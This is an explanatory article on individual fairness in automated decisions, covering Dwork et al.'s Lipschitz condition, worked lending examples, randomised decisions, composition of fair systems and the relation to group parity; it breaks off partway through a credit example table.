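# Individual fairness through similarity: Dwork et al.'s rule, Lahoti et al.'s methods, and soft versus hard grouping

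## What it means to treat similar people similarly

Individual fairness requires automated decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or bail, to treat people similarly when they are similar for the task at hand. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, expressed this requirement as a mathematical constraint on decision systems. The constraint assumes that there is already a measure of how similar any two people are. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *iFair*, built a method for applying the idea to real records, and they later built a second, Pairwise Fair Representations. Most other work on fairness in machine learning has aimed at group fairness, which requires some statistic of the decisions, such as the approval rate, to be equal across named groups.

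A list of job candidates shows how the two can come apart. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA*IR*, collected the first forty profiles that Xing, a German careers site similar to LinkedIn, returned for each of several dozen job searches. One search, from January 2017, was for "Brand Strategist". Lahoti and colleagues print part of the result, and four of the forty candidates are enough to see the problem:

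| Rank on Xing | Gender | Work experience (months) | Education (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | male | 146 | 57 |
| 5 | male | 139 | 25 |
| 10 | female | 220 | 102 |
| 30 | female | 123 | 56 |

The top ten for "Brand Strategist" held five men and five women, and it passed a gender-balance test that Zehlike and colleagues had designed for ranked lists. At every position, the test compares the number of candidates of the protected gender so far with the number expected from tosses of a coin weighted to a target share. With a target of one half and a 10% tolerance for false alarms, a list needs at least one such candidate in the first four places, two in the first seven and three in the first nine. The "Brand Strategist" list had two, three and four women at those points. A search for "economist" put one woman in the first nine places and failed the test even with a target of 40%.

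The woman at rank 30 had 16 months less work experience than the man at rank 5 but 31 months more education. Recruiters read such lists from the top and many stop early, so the gap in rank may well have decided whether anyone saw her profile. The gender balance of the top ten doesn't protect her, because it depends on how many women are included, not which ones. Her complaint doesn't depend on her gender, since a man with the same record at rank 30 could make it too.

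Lahoti and colleagues call the list far from fair to individuals, but they base that judgment on two recorded attributes. Xing's ordering is proprietary. Zehlike and colleagues built a score from work experience, education and profile views, but it did not in general approximate Xing's order. *What's in a Query* (2025), which reuses the data, notes that they contain no relevance scores. The woman at rank 30 may or may not have lacked a skill that the man at rank 5 had. Calling the pair unfairly treated assumes that the two were similar for this job, and deciding who is similar is most of the difficulty of individual fairness.

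### The basic terms on one small example

A classifier is a rule that sorts people into outcomes, such as "approve" and "refuse" for a loan. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) illustrates the field's vocabulary with an invented hiring classifier and twelve applicants, seven men and five women. The classifier gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and hires everyone who scores 0.5 or more. Each applicant's record also includes the past decision, hired or rejected, from the data used to train the classifier.

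A randomised classifier gives each person a probability of each outcome. Under the fixed cut-off, an applicant who scores 0.5 gets the job and one who scores 0.3 doesn't. A randomised classifier could instead give them 50% and 30% chances of getting it. Dwork and colleagues use randomised classifiers because probabilities, unlike yes-or-no decisions, can differ by small amounts. This lets them cap the difference in treatment between two people at the distance between them (the Lipschitz condition).

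A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or gender, that should not be a ground for worse treatment. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, link these attributes to anti-discrimination law, which also covers religion, age, disability and sexual orientation. A lender that charges applicants over sixty higher interest because of their age is treating them worse on the basis of a protected attribute. The group that needs protecting can change with the task. In the Xing data, Zehlike and colleagues protected women in the search for economists and men in the search for market research analysts.

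Statistical parity, the simplest form of group fairness, requires that each group receive each outcome at the same rate. In the hiring example, the classifier hires four of the seven men (57%) and two of the five women (40%), so it violates statistical parity.

Equality of error rates is a different group requirement that takes into account who deserved what. A lender makes a false negative when it refuses someone who would have repaid, and a false positive when it approves someone who defaults. Equality of error rates requires each kind of mistake to be equally common in every group. If we treat the past hiring decisions as correct, the classifier's decisions on the twelve applicants meet this requirement for false positives but not for false negatives. It wrongly hires one of the two men and one of the two women who should have been rejected. It wrongly rejects two of the five men (40%)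 and two of the three women (67%) who should have been hired. Because earlier recruiters made the decisions we treat as correct, a classifier with equal error rates would agree with those recruiters equally often about men and women, which is of little value if the recruiters were biased.

Neither group requirement addresses the oddest result in the example, that a woman and a man with identical records get opposite outcomes. Both have an education level of 8 and a job experience value of 2, are 26 and married, and are marked as hired in the past data. The classifier scores the man 0.5 and hires him, but scores the woman 0.1 and rejects her. If the employer hired a different rejected woman to narrow the gap in hiring rates, the rates would be 60% for women and 57% for men, but the identical pair would still be treated differently. Individual fairness rules out opposite outcomes for this pair,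 whatever the group hiring rates are.

Researchers who test such methods also use the terms "representation" and "AUC". A representation is a transformed version of a person's record that the decision model receives in place of the original. A loan applicant's income, postcode and age might become a new set of numbers that keeps what predicts repayment and removes, as far as possible, what reveals the applicant's ethnicity. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the hiring example, eight applicants count as positive and four as negative, which makes 32 pairs. The scores put the right person ahead in 19 of them, counting ties as half, so the AUC is 0.59. Lahoti and colleagues use the AUC to measure how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is made fairer.

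### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Dwork and colleagues argue that removing race or gender from a model's data does not ensure fairness, because other attributes, alone or together, often carry the same information. They call the removal "fairness through blindness" and the problem redundant encoding. Redlining, the practice of denying financial services to particular neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or people of color, is an example. A bank can redline using addresses, without any data on race.

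The encoding can be unintentional. Makhlouf and colleagues describe an admissions system at St George's Hospital Medical School that was trained on past decisions by human screeners. The screeners had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, which non-native English speakers made more often. The system learned to associate race, birthplace and address with rejection, and continued to do so after non-native applicants' English had improved.

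Lahoti and colleagues removed the protected attribute from five public datasets, including Xing, and trained a simple model to guess each person's group from the remaining data. The model still guessed fairly well.

Language models, which many employers now use to screen résumés, are better at this kind of guessing. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote one résumé for each of 100 job advertisements in Singapore and made forty variants of each. The variants differed only in languages spoken, school activities, volunteering and hobbies, and none included a name. The models they tested inferred the intended ethnicity with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) between 0.925 and 0.997, and the intended gender with scores between 0.911 and 0.980. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, relied almost entirely on the languages to infer ethnicity, and its score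 fell from 0.97 to 0.13 without them. Its score for gender was 0.47 with languages alone, and rose to 0.77 when the researchers added activities, 0.86 when they also added volunteering and 0.98 when they also added hobbies. An employer could therefore remove most of the information about ethnicity by deleting the languages, but could not do the same for gender by deleting any single line.

Across the 18 models, résumés with the markers of Chinese men most often ranked first, and those with the markers of Malay and Indian women tended to rank last. The average gap between the best-treated and worst-treated group was modest, about 0.06 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately chose stereotyped markers, so real résumés probably reveal less about ethnicity and gender.

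*Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) suggests that redacting names would do little to hide an applicant's race. Four language models identified Black applicants in 45.8% of answers when shown only a name and honorific, and in at least 98.5% when shown the full record, including affiliations and languages.

Guessing a candidate's group does harm when the guess affects the decision. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added one line to anonymised résumés, a membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). This biased the models' interview decisions in favour of Black candidates, so a developer cannot assume that any leftover bias will favour white candidates. The colleges also differ in prestige and region, and Karvonen and Marks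 concede they cannot fully isolate race as the cause. Their best evidence that race played a part is that the bias shrank a good deal when they neutralised the models' internal representation of race, which they had located using unrelated examples.

Deleting group membership from the data can also remove information that a fair decision needs. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority culture that steers its most talented students towards engineering, while the majority steers its most talented towards finance. If an organisation looks for talented people by their finance background, without knowing who belongs to which culture, it will pick the weaker members of the minority. It needs to know group membership to see that a minority engineer and a majority financier are alike for its purpose. The "awareness" in the paper's title comes from the similarity measure, which defines how alike any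 two people are for the task.

Individual fairness handles redundant encoding by constraining how people are treated, without restricting the model's inputs. If the similarity measure assigns two loan applicants a distance of zero, they must get the same chance of approval, however many proxies for race the lender's model uses. This protection depends on the measure, and one that counts postcode as relevant to creditworthiness allows redlining.

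### The COMPAS data

Researchers test fairness methods on a handful of public datasets. Perhaps the most widely used comes from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that estimates from a questionnaire how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the scores, personal details and later arrests of defendants whom Broward County, Florida, had screened with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014.

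ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants because its false positive rates differed by race. The tool's maker, Northpointe, defended it using other measures, and the dispute prompted much of the research on competing definitions of fairness.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica's file of 7,214 people wrongly includes 998 reoffenders who were screened too recently to have the intended two years of follow-up. This error raises the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, adds that the data lack several risk factors used by the real COMPAS tool, and it relays advice against demonstrating new methods on these data at all. Comparing two methods on the same COMPAS file can still be informative about the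 methods, but it is poor evidence about defendants.

### Three open questions

Putting the principle into practice raises three questions. What does the rule require of a classifier, and what does a lender or employer lose by following it? Where does the similarity measure come from, when two candidates for the same job may be similar on one set of attributes but not on another? And what changes when a method replaces hard groups, which a person is either in or out of, with continuous weights that let someone belong partly to several groups?

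## Dwork et al.'s rule and how to optimise under it

Dwork and colleagues describe a decision system with a set V of individuals, a set A of outcomes and a mapping M from people to chances. For a lender, V could be this month's loan applicants, and A could contain just "approve" and "refuse". The mapping gives each person x a probability distribution over the outcomes, written Mx. If x has a 30% chance of a loan, Mx puts 0.3 on "approve" and 0.7 on "refuse". The system is individually fair if, for every pair of people x and y in V,

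D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

The right-hand side is the similarity metric, the distance between the two people for the task. D measures how far apart their probability distributions are. The inequality is called the Lipschitz condition, after the mathematical term for a function whose output changes at a limited rate as its input changes.

The condition limits how differently a system may treat two people. Applicants who are far apart may have very different chances of getting a loan, but the condition doesn't require this. A lender that gives everyone a 10% chance, or refuses everyone, satisfies the condition, so a strong applicant cannot use it to complain that the lender treats her no better than a weak one.

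The function d can't be negative, it must be the same in both directions, and the distance from a person to herself must be zero. A metric usually must also satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The Lipschitz condition works without this, because the limits along the detour still apply. Suppose a regulator sets d(A, C) at 0.9 but d(A, B) at 0.1 and d(B, C) at 0.2. A's and C's chances can still differ by at most 0.3, because A's can differ from B's by at most 0.1 and B's from C's by at most 0.2.

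### Two measures of a difference in treatment

Dwork and colleagues consider two choices for D. One is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions give each outcome. If one visitor to a website has chances of 50%, 30% and 20% of seeing three credit card offers, and another has chances of 45%, 30% and 25%, the total variation distance is half of (0.05 + 0 + 0.05), or 0.05. For a yes-or-no decision, it is the difference between the two chances of a yes.

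Total variation distance is never more than 1, so the scale of the metric matters. If the metric puts the best and worst credit risks in the country 0.3 apart, no lender following the rule can give them approval probabilities that differ by more than 30 percentage points. Whoever sets the metric therefore has to scale it so that very dissimilar people are close to 1 apart and similar people are close to 0 apart.

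The alternative, relative ℓ∞ distance, compares chances by their ratio. It is the largest value, over all outcomes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the larger chance to the smaller. Under this version of the condition, no outcome can be more than e^d(x, y) times as likely for one person as for the other. At a distance of 0.1, the factor is about 1.105. At a distance of 5, it is about 148, so one person can have a 0.5% chance of a loan while the other has a 74% chance. Because the ratio has no upper limit, the metric can assign arbitrarily large distances to very dissimilar people, and the condition then barely restricts how differently a lender treats them.

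For similar people, the ratio version is stricter. If x has a 1% chance of a loan and y is at distance 0.1, total variation allows y a chance of up to 11%, while the ratio version allows about 1.1%. If x has no chance, nobody at a finite distance from x can have any chance under the ratio version. Any mapping that satisfies the ratio version also satisfies the total variation version with the same d.

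### Vendor, data owner and metric setter

The framework divides the work among several parties because Dwork and colleagues do not trust the vendor, the company that wants to sort people. Their example is a tracking network called x+1, described in a 2010 article in *The Wall Street Journal*. The network collected web users' browsing history, location and shopping habits and put each person into one of 66 groups. One group, "White Picket Fences", held people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income of just over $50,000. Capital One used the groups to decide which credit card to show each visitor. This raised concerns about steering, the illegal practice of guiding minority customers towards worse credit offers.

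In this example, Capital One is the vendor, and the tracking network is the data owner, which holds the records and classifies people. The vendor can express its commercial interests through a loss function L(x, a), its loss if person x gets outcome a. An outside party, perhaps a regulator or a civil rights organisation, supplies the metric, which is public and open to revision. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, add that the people who design the metric may have information that the model's developer lacks, such as sensitive attributes that the law keeps out of the model.

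This arrangement leaves the vendor a lot of freedom. A metric of creditworthiness measures how similar applicants are but doesn't determine which of them a lender should prefer, so one company can use it to target people with good credit and another to target people with poor credit. The cap on unequal treatment holds whatever the vendor's motives are, so nobody has to examine them. However, the data owner must be trustworthy, and a tracking network that does business with the vendor may not be.

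### The linear program

Subject to the condition, the data owner looks for the mapping that costs the vendor least. Writing Mx(a) for the chance that person x gets outcome a, the problem is to choose all these chances so as to

- minimise the average, over everyone in V, of the expected loss, which for person x is the sum of Mx(a) · L(x, a) over all outcomes a,
- while keeping D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x and y,
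- and making each person's chances non-negative, with a sum of 1.

This is a linear program, a problem in which the quantity to minimise and all the limits are sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. Standard software solves such problems efficiently. Total variation distance contains absolute values, which are not linear but can be replaced with linear inequalities. For a yes-or-no decision, the requirement that two chances differ by at most 0.1 becomes two linear inequalities, one for each direction. The ratio version is already linear, since it reduces to inequalities of the form Mx(a) ≤ e^d(x, y) · My(a).

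The program always has a solution, because treating everyone identically satisfies every limit, though this can be expensive for the vendor. The limits are constraints that must hold for every pair of people, however much the vendor would profit from an exception. If they were penalties instead, a lender that stood to gain enough could accept the penalty and treat two similar applicants differently.

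The program also grows quickly with the number of people. A lender with 1,000 applicants has 499,500 pairs and so 999,000 inequalities for a yes-or-no decision, and one with a million applicants has about a trillion. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) still treats the Lipschitz condition as the standard formulation of individual fairness, but notes that several later methods enforce it only among near neighbours to keep the computation manageable. The solution also gives chances only for the people in V, not for anyone who applies later.

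### Three applicants, worked by hand

Suppose a lender has three applicants, A, B and C, with distances d(A, B) = 0.1, d(B, C) = 0.2 and d(A, C) = 0.3 under the metric. The lender thinks A would repay and the others would not. It loses 2 if it refuses A, 1 if it approves B and 3 if it approves C. With no fairness condition, it would approve A, refuse the others and lose nothing.

Call the three approval chances a, b and c, and use total variation distance. The total expected loss is

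2(1 − a) + b + 3c

If the lender refuses everyone, it loses 2. Raising A's chance saves 2 per unit of probability, and the lender can do this without adding any loss until A reaches 0.1, the most by which A may exceed B. After that, any rise for A requires an equal rise for B, but the lender still gains because it saves 2 on A and loses 1 on B. When A reaches 0.3 and B reaches 0.2, both are at their maximum distance from C, who is still at 0. Going further would mean raising all three together, which would save 2 and lose 4, so the lender stops.

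| Rule | A's chance | B's chance | C's chance | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness condition | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Best rule under the condition | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.6 |

No other set of chances does better. The condition requires a − b ≤ 0.1 and a − c ≤ 0.3, and adding these gives 2a − b − c ≤ 0.4. The loss is 2 − (2a − b − 3c), and since c can't be negative, it is at least 1.6. (Dwork and colleagues minimise the average loss per person, about 0.53 here, which leads to the same chances.)

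A lender that specialises in poor credit could use the same metric to favour C over A. If it loses 2 by refusing C, 1 by approving B and 3 by approving A, its expected loss is lowest, at 1.5, when the chances of approval are 0 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.3 for C.

Under the ratio version of D, the original lender's best policy changes to refusing everyone. With the same distances, B's chance of approval has to be at least 0.905 times A's, and C's at least 0.741 times A's. Each unit of approval probability for A then reduces the lender's loss by 2 on A but adds 0.905 on B and 2.22 on C. The distances would have to be about three times as large before giving A any chance of approval reduced the total loss. The same distance can therefore affect applicants quite differently, depending on which D is used with it.

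### Why the rule needs lotteries

Without randomisation, each applicant's chance of approval is either 0 or 1, so two applicants' chances differ by 0 or 1. The lender must therefore give the same answer to any two applicants whose distance is below 1. All three distances in the example are below 1, so the lender must either approve everyone, at a loss of 4, or refuse everyone, at a loss of 2. The lottery reduces the loss to 1.6 and gives A and B some chance of a loan.

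The problem gets worse in a large population. If A is less than 1 away from B, B is less than 1 away from C, and so on down a chain of applicants, a fixed yes-or-no rule has to give everyone in the chain the same decision. It can separate people only where the metric splits them into blocks at the full distance of 1 from each other. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, call a metric trivial if every distance is 0 or 1, and they consider such metrics unlikely in practice because they would amount to something like perfect prediction. The ratio version is even stricter, since it puts a certain yes and a certain no infinitely far apart.

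The Lipschitz condition limits each person's chances but doesn't specify how the lender draws the outcomes. Suppose the lender draws separately for each applicant. A gets a loan and B doesn't with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the reverse happens with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. They get different answers 38% of the time, although their chances differ by only 10 points. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, study a way to avoid this. The lender draws one random number between 0 and 1 and approves everyone whose chance is at least that high. If the number is below 0.2, A and B both get loans; between 0.2 and 0.3, only A does; above 0.3, neither does. They now get different answers 10% of the time, which equals the distance between them.

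Wu and colleagues proved that this shared threshold preserves the fairness condition perfectly, and that giving people independent thresholds can be almost as unfair as tossing a coin for each person. But the shared threshold makes the number of approvals vary more from one draw to the next. In the example, the lender approves nobody 70% of the time, compared with 56% under separate draws. Wu and colleagues also proved that no finite collection of fixed rules can satisfy the condition exactly over a continuous range of people, because wherever a fixed rule switches from no to yes, the people just on either side are almost identical. A lender that chooses at random among 1,000 fixed rules will violate the condition by at least 0.001 for some pairs.

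Wu and colleagues point out two problems with randomised decisions. The same person may get different answers on different days, which seems unfair, and someone who can keep trying will eventually get through even a very accurate randomised filter. Drawing the threshold at random once and keeping it avoids both problems, but the system then works as an ordinary cut-off, and its fairness comes only from the initial draw.

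Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, defend lotteries on moral grounds. They draw on the philosopher John Broome's argument that when several people have a claim to something only some can have, each should get a chance in proportion to the strength of their claim. Two patients with equal claims to one kidney should have equal chances, and a patient with a slightly weaker claim should still have some chance. Jain and colleagues add that predictions about people are uncertain. In a standard census dataset, 95% of individuals have recorded features that appear with both high and low incomes, so a fixed rule makes the same mistake about the same people every time.

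This argument requires a strictly better chance for the stronger claim and some chance for every claim, whereas the Lipschitz condition allows the lender to refuse everyone or to leave C's chance at zero. If C had any claim to a loan, the best rule in the example would be fair by Dwork and colleagues' standard and unfair by Broome's.

### The link to differential privacy

The ratio version of the condition has the same form as differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics about a database while revealing little about any one person in it. The keeper of the database randomizes each answer so that adding or removing one person's record changes the chance of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a small number that sets the strength of the protection.

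Dwork and colleagues show that differential privacy is a special case of individual fairness, with databases in place of people. V is the set of all possible databases and A is the set of possible answers. The distance between two databases is ε times the number of records that are in one but not the other. With ε = 0.1, the probability of any particular answer differs by a factor of at most 1.105 between databases one record apart, and at most 2.72 between databases ten records apart. The analyst who asks the question takes the vendor's role, and the analyst's loss is the error in the answer. Solving the linear program then gives the most accurate private way to answer.

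The analogy with differential privacy lets researchers borrow its tools. Dwork and colleagues, for example, use the exponential mechanism to build fair mappings without solving the full linear program. The analogy is weakest at the metric. Counting the records in which two databases differ is easy and uncontroversial, but deciding how far apart two loan applicants are requires a judgment about what matters for lending.

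A private system is not necessarily a fair one. *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022), a survey, notes that private mechanisms are individually fair as long as the distances are the ones used in the definition of privacy, which are distances between databases. A bank that publishes differentially private statistics about its customers has protected their records, but its loan decisions could still be as arbitrary as before. The survey adds that research which finds a conflict between privacy and fairness typically uses group fairness.

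### Processing the outcome afterwards

Individual fairness, like differential privacy, is closed under post-processing. If a mapping satisfies the Lipschitz condition, then applying any further procedure, even a random one, to its output gives a result that also satisfies the condition. This holds for both versions of D.

In the Capital One example, the tracking network would assign each visitor to a group at random, with probabilities that satisfy the condition, and the bank would choose a card for each group. Suppose the total variation distance between two visitors' group probabilities is 0.05. That distance is the largest difference between their probabilities of landing in any set of groups, so whichever groups the bank shows its best card to, the visitors' chances of seeing it differ by at most 5 percentage points. The same limit holds if the bank shows the card to everyone in one group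 and a random half of another.

The guarantee depends on the bank seeing only the group. If the bank also looks up the visitor's address, it can treat two similar people differently. Dwork and Ilvento make the same point with an employment platform that labels programmers as high, medium or low skill. Fair labels lead to fair interview invitations if employers act on the label alone.

The further procedure must also act on the outcome that was drawn, not on the chances themselves. Suppose the data owner passes on the three applicants' approval chances of 0.3, 0.2 and 0 as scores, and the lender approves everyone above 0.25. A gets a loan and B doesn't, although they are 0.1 apart. This matters because many systems produce scores to which someone later applies a cut-off. Kim and colleagues state the condition for scores as |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y) + τ, where τ is a small allowance, but scores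 that meet it can still lead to opposite decisions for nearly identical people.

### Combining several fair systems

Several systems can each satisfy the condition and still violate it in combination. Dwork and Ilvento give the example of students who apply to more than one college and need only one acceptance. Suppose two students are at distance 0.49 and their chances of acceptance at each college are 0.5 and 0.01, which the condition just allows. If both apply to two such colleges, their chances of at least one acceptance are 0.75 and about 0.02. The gap is then 0.73, which is more than the condition allows.

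The gap after two applications equals the original gap multiplied by (2 − p − q), where p and q are the two students' chances at one college. It widens when p + q is less than 1 and narrows when p + q is more than 1. As applications increase, both students' chances of at least one acceptance approach certainty and the gap closes. In this example, though, the gap is about 0.90 after ten colleges, and the students would need to apply to 71 before it fell back below 0.49. Dwork and Ilvento assume that students apply to perhaps five or ten. They found that adding colleges preserves fairness if every student already has at least an even chance of one acceptance under fair rules, and each added college is fair and gives everyone at least an even chance.

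The three loan applicants are in the unsafe range. If they apply to two lenders that use the same best rule and draw independently, their chances of getting at least one loan become 0.51, 0.36 and 0, and all three pairs break the condition. If A applies to both lenders while an identical applicant has time to apply to only one, their chances are 0.51 and 0.3, even though the distance between them is zero.

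Repetition is much easier to manage in differential privacy than in fair classification. When an analyst receives answers from two private systems with protection levels ε₁ and ε₂, the combination is private at level ε₁ + ε₂, even if the systems don't coordinate. Fairness has a similar bound when the systems all perform the same task with the same metric. Two separate decisions can at most double the permitted difference, so if A and C are 0.3 apart, their combined outcomes can differ by at most 0.6. A database keeper can plan for this by giving each answer a smaller share of a total privacy budget. The two lenders can't, because they don't know about each other, and the distance between A and C as borrowers is still 0.3 however many lenders they approach.

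Different tasks with different metrics cause larger failures. Dwork and Ilvento describe ten equally qualified students whom a university admits. Two have outside funding, five need a quarter of their tuition paid and three need all of it. The financial aid office can't afford to help everyone, so it gives each student the same chance of a full package. Each office has treated the students identically, but if the chance of aid is 50%, the two students with funding can certainly attend and each of the others has only a 50% chance of attending. Whether this is unfair depends on the metric for the combined decision. If that metric measures only academic qualification, all ten students are at distance zero and their unequal chances of attending break the condition.

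Advertisers who compete for one slot on a web page can produce the same effect without any contact. Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids to show each of them its advertisement with probability 0.8. One of them is a new parent, so a seller of household goods bids for that person with probability 0.6 and for the other with probability 0.1. If the seller always outbids the employer, the new parent sees the job advertisement 32% of the time and the other person 72% of the time. Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two tasks with nontrivial metrics, and any way of settling who wins the slot, there are fair classifiers whose combination is unfair in this way. They cite field research in which competition for women's attention caused advertisements for science and technology careers that were intended to be gender-neutral to reach men and women unevenly.

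They also offer a remedy, in which the website picks one advertiser at random, with the same odds for every visitor, and then runs only that advertiser's classifier. If the advertisers are equally likely to be picked, both people in the example see the job advertisement 40% of the time. The drawback is that the website shows fewer advertisements, since the slot stays empty when the chosen advertiser doesn't want the visitor.

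Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, found that unfairness can be unlimited when one fair decision feeds into another. A company might hire a whole team at random, so that every candidate has the same chance, and later promote every member of one team and nobody from any other. Hiring treats all candidates alike and promotion treats all members of a team alike, yet two equally good employees can have very different careers. More realistically, a company might pair each minority recruit with a more qualified majority colleague, perhaps as a mentor, and then promote the best performer in each team, who would rarely be the minority recruit. An auditor who checked hiring and promotions separately would find nothing wrong. The paper proposes selecting teams so that similar people have similar chances of ending up with each kind of colleague.

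Group fairness has the same weakness. In *Fairness under Competition*, Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz (2025) showed that a market can be unfair overall even when each competing firm's classifier satisfies a requirement such as Equal Opportunity, under which qualified members of every group are equally likely to get a yes. They also showed that correcting a biased firm's algorithm can make the overall outcome less fair. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) applies Dwork and Ilvento's result to chains of AI models, in which a language model such as ChatGPT passes its output to an image generator. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), little is understood about how fairness guarantees combine across AI systems, whereas combining privacy guarantees has been studied extensively.

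Two lenders could keep the three applicants' chances within the condition by sharing the same random threshold. Each applicant would then get a loan from both lenders or from neither, so the chances of at least one loan would stay at 0.3, 0.2 and 0, but applying to a second lender would help no one. This is an extreme form of algorithmic monoculture, in which decision-makers that rely on the same model or data turn down the same people. Jain and colleagues report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the hiring software vendor HireVue, and they recommend lotteries partly to stop the same candidates from losing everywhere.

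Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask to what extent several firms can train models on the same dataset without all of them failing the same person. The answer depends on where the mistakes come from. If they come from randomness in training, and the training method is stable in a particular technical sense, retraining on the same data with fresh randomness makes it exponentially less likely that every firm's model gets a given person wrong. If the data contain nobody from a small group of qualified people, retraining doesn't help, and every lender may refuse the same good borrower until someone collects more data.

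## When the rule also equalises outcomes between groups

A lender can satisfy either statistical parity or the Lipschitz condition without satisfying the other. Dwork and colleagues found that parity does little to protect individuals, and that the Lipschitz condition guarantees parity only when the two groups are close together under the metric.

Dwork et al. do see a use for parity. If a group's members are as likely as everyone else to receive each outcome, the outcome reveals nothing about who belongs to the group, so a company that sees only the outcome can't use it as a stand-in for race.

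### How parity can hold while individuals are wronged

An organisation can satisfy parity and still choose the wrong people by mistake. If it hires 5% of each group, but only from finance, it misses the most talented students in a minority that steers them towards engineering. Dwork and colleagues call this case reduced utility, because the organisation is also worse off.

Dwork and colleagues describe a "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which a company deliberately picks unqualified members of a group to give the group a bad track record, which it can later cite as a reason not to deal with them. Carelessness can have the same effect. They report that some firms, knowing that auditors count their interviews with minority candidates, invite enough of them but take less care to invite the best.

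Their last case, subset targeting, works because parity for a group doesn't imply parity for its subgroups. Suppose a tenth of HIV-positive people have AIDS, and an advertiser wants to avoid that tenth. It can put everyone with AIDS into one category, together with a random tenth of HIV-negative people. The category then contains the same share of both groups, 10%. If the advertiser refuses to deal with anyone in the category, it turns away every customer with AIDS but only a tenth of its HIV-negative ones.

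With a sound metric, the Lipschitz condition prevents careless selection. If the metric puts a strong minority candidate at distance zero from a majority candidate who is certain to get an interview, the minority candidate must be certain to get one too. Dwork and colleagues leave open how well the condition would protect people with AIDS. That depends on how far the metric places them from everyone else.

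Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, defend parity against part of this criticism. They argue that an organisation that minimises its losses subject to parity has to choose carefully within every group, because random picks would cost it money. It can also decide how much disparity to tolerate in return for lower losses. This answers the charge of carelessness but not the charge of malice, because a company that wants a group to fail will put that aim into its loss function.

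### The largest gap the condition permits

The earthmover distance measures how far apart two groups are under the metric. If each group is a pile of earth of the same total weight, spread over the positions of its members, the earthmover distance is the least average distance the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other. It is zero if the two groups have the same mix of people.

Dwork and colleagues proved that when D is total variation distance and no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest gap in outcome rates the Lipschitz condition allows between two groups equals the earthmover distance between them.

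Half of the proof needs only a coupling, which is a way of pairing the members of one group, S, with the members of the other, T. A coupling may split people into shares, so that one member of S is half paired with one member of T and half with another, as long as everyone within a group counts equally. The gap between the groups' approval rates is the average difference between paired people's chances of approval. The Lipschitz condition limits each difference to d(x, y), the distance between the two people, so the gap can't exceed the average distance between paired people. This holds for every coupling, so the gap can't exceed the smallest such average, which is the earthmover distance.

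The other half shows that some fair rule reaches this limit. Finding the fair rule with the widest gap is a linear program. Its dual, a companion linear program with the same optimal value, is the problem of moving the earth with the least work. Distances must be at most 1 because otherwise the widest-gap rule might need chances below 0 or above 1.

This half also requires the triangle inequality. The regulator who sets d(A, C) at 0.9 violates it, because the distances from A to B and from B to C add up to only 0.3. If one group consists of A and the other of C, the earth mover's distance between the groups is 0.9 when mass moves directly from A to C, but no fair rule can give them chances more than 0.3 apart.

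For the ratio version of D, the earthmover distance is still an upper limit on the gap, but the true maximum may be smaller. Dwork and colleagues left open what that maximum is.

The theorem describes the worst fair rule, which a lender might never use. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2023) shows how a decision-maker can open a gap without breaking the condition, for example by reversing the order of people within a range of scores. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.6, while half of another group scores 0.5 and half scores 0.7, so both groups average 0.6. The lender changes 0.5 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.7 to 0.6. No two people's scores are further apart than before, so scores that were individually fair remain so. But the first group now averages 0.5, while the second still averages 0.6. Räz notes that such a change can also open a gap that nobody intended.

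### A credit example with numbers

Dwork and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a lender that has two advertisements, one offering better loan terms than the other. The metric sorts people into two tight clusters by something like a credit score. Group S is a tenth of the population, and T is everyone else. In a population of 1,000, their proportions give these numbers:

| Group | Low-score cluster | High-score cluster | Total |
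|---|---|---|---|
| S | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| T | 90 | 810 | 900 |

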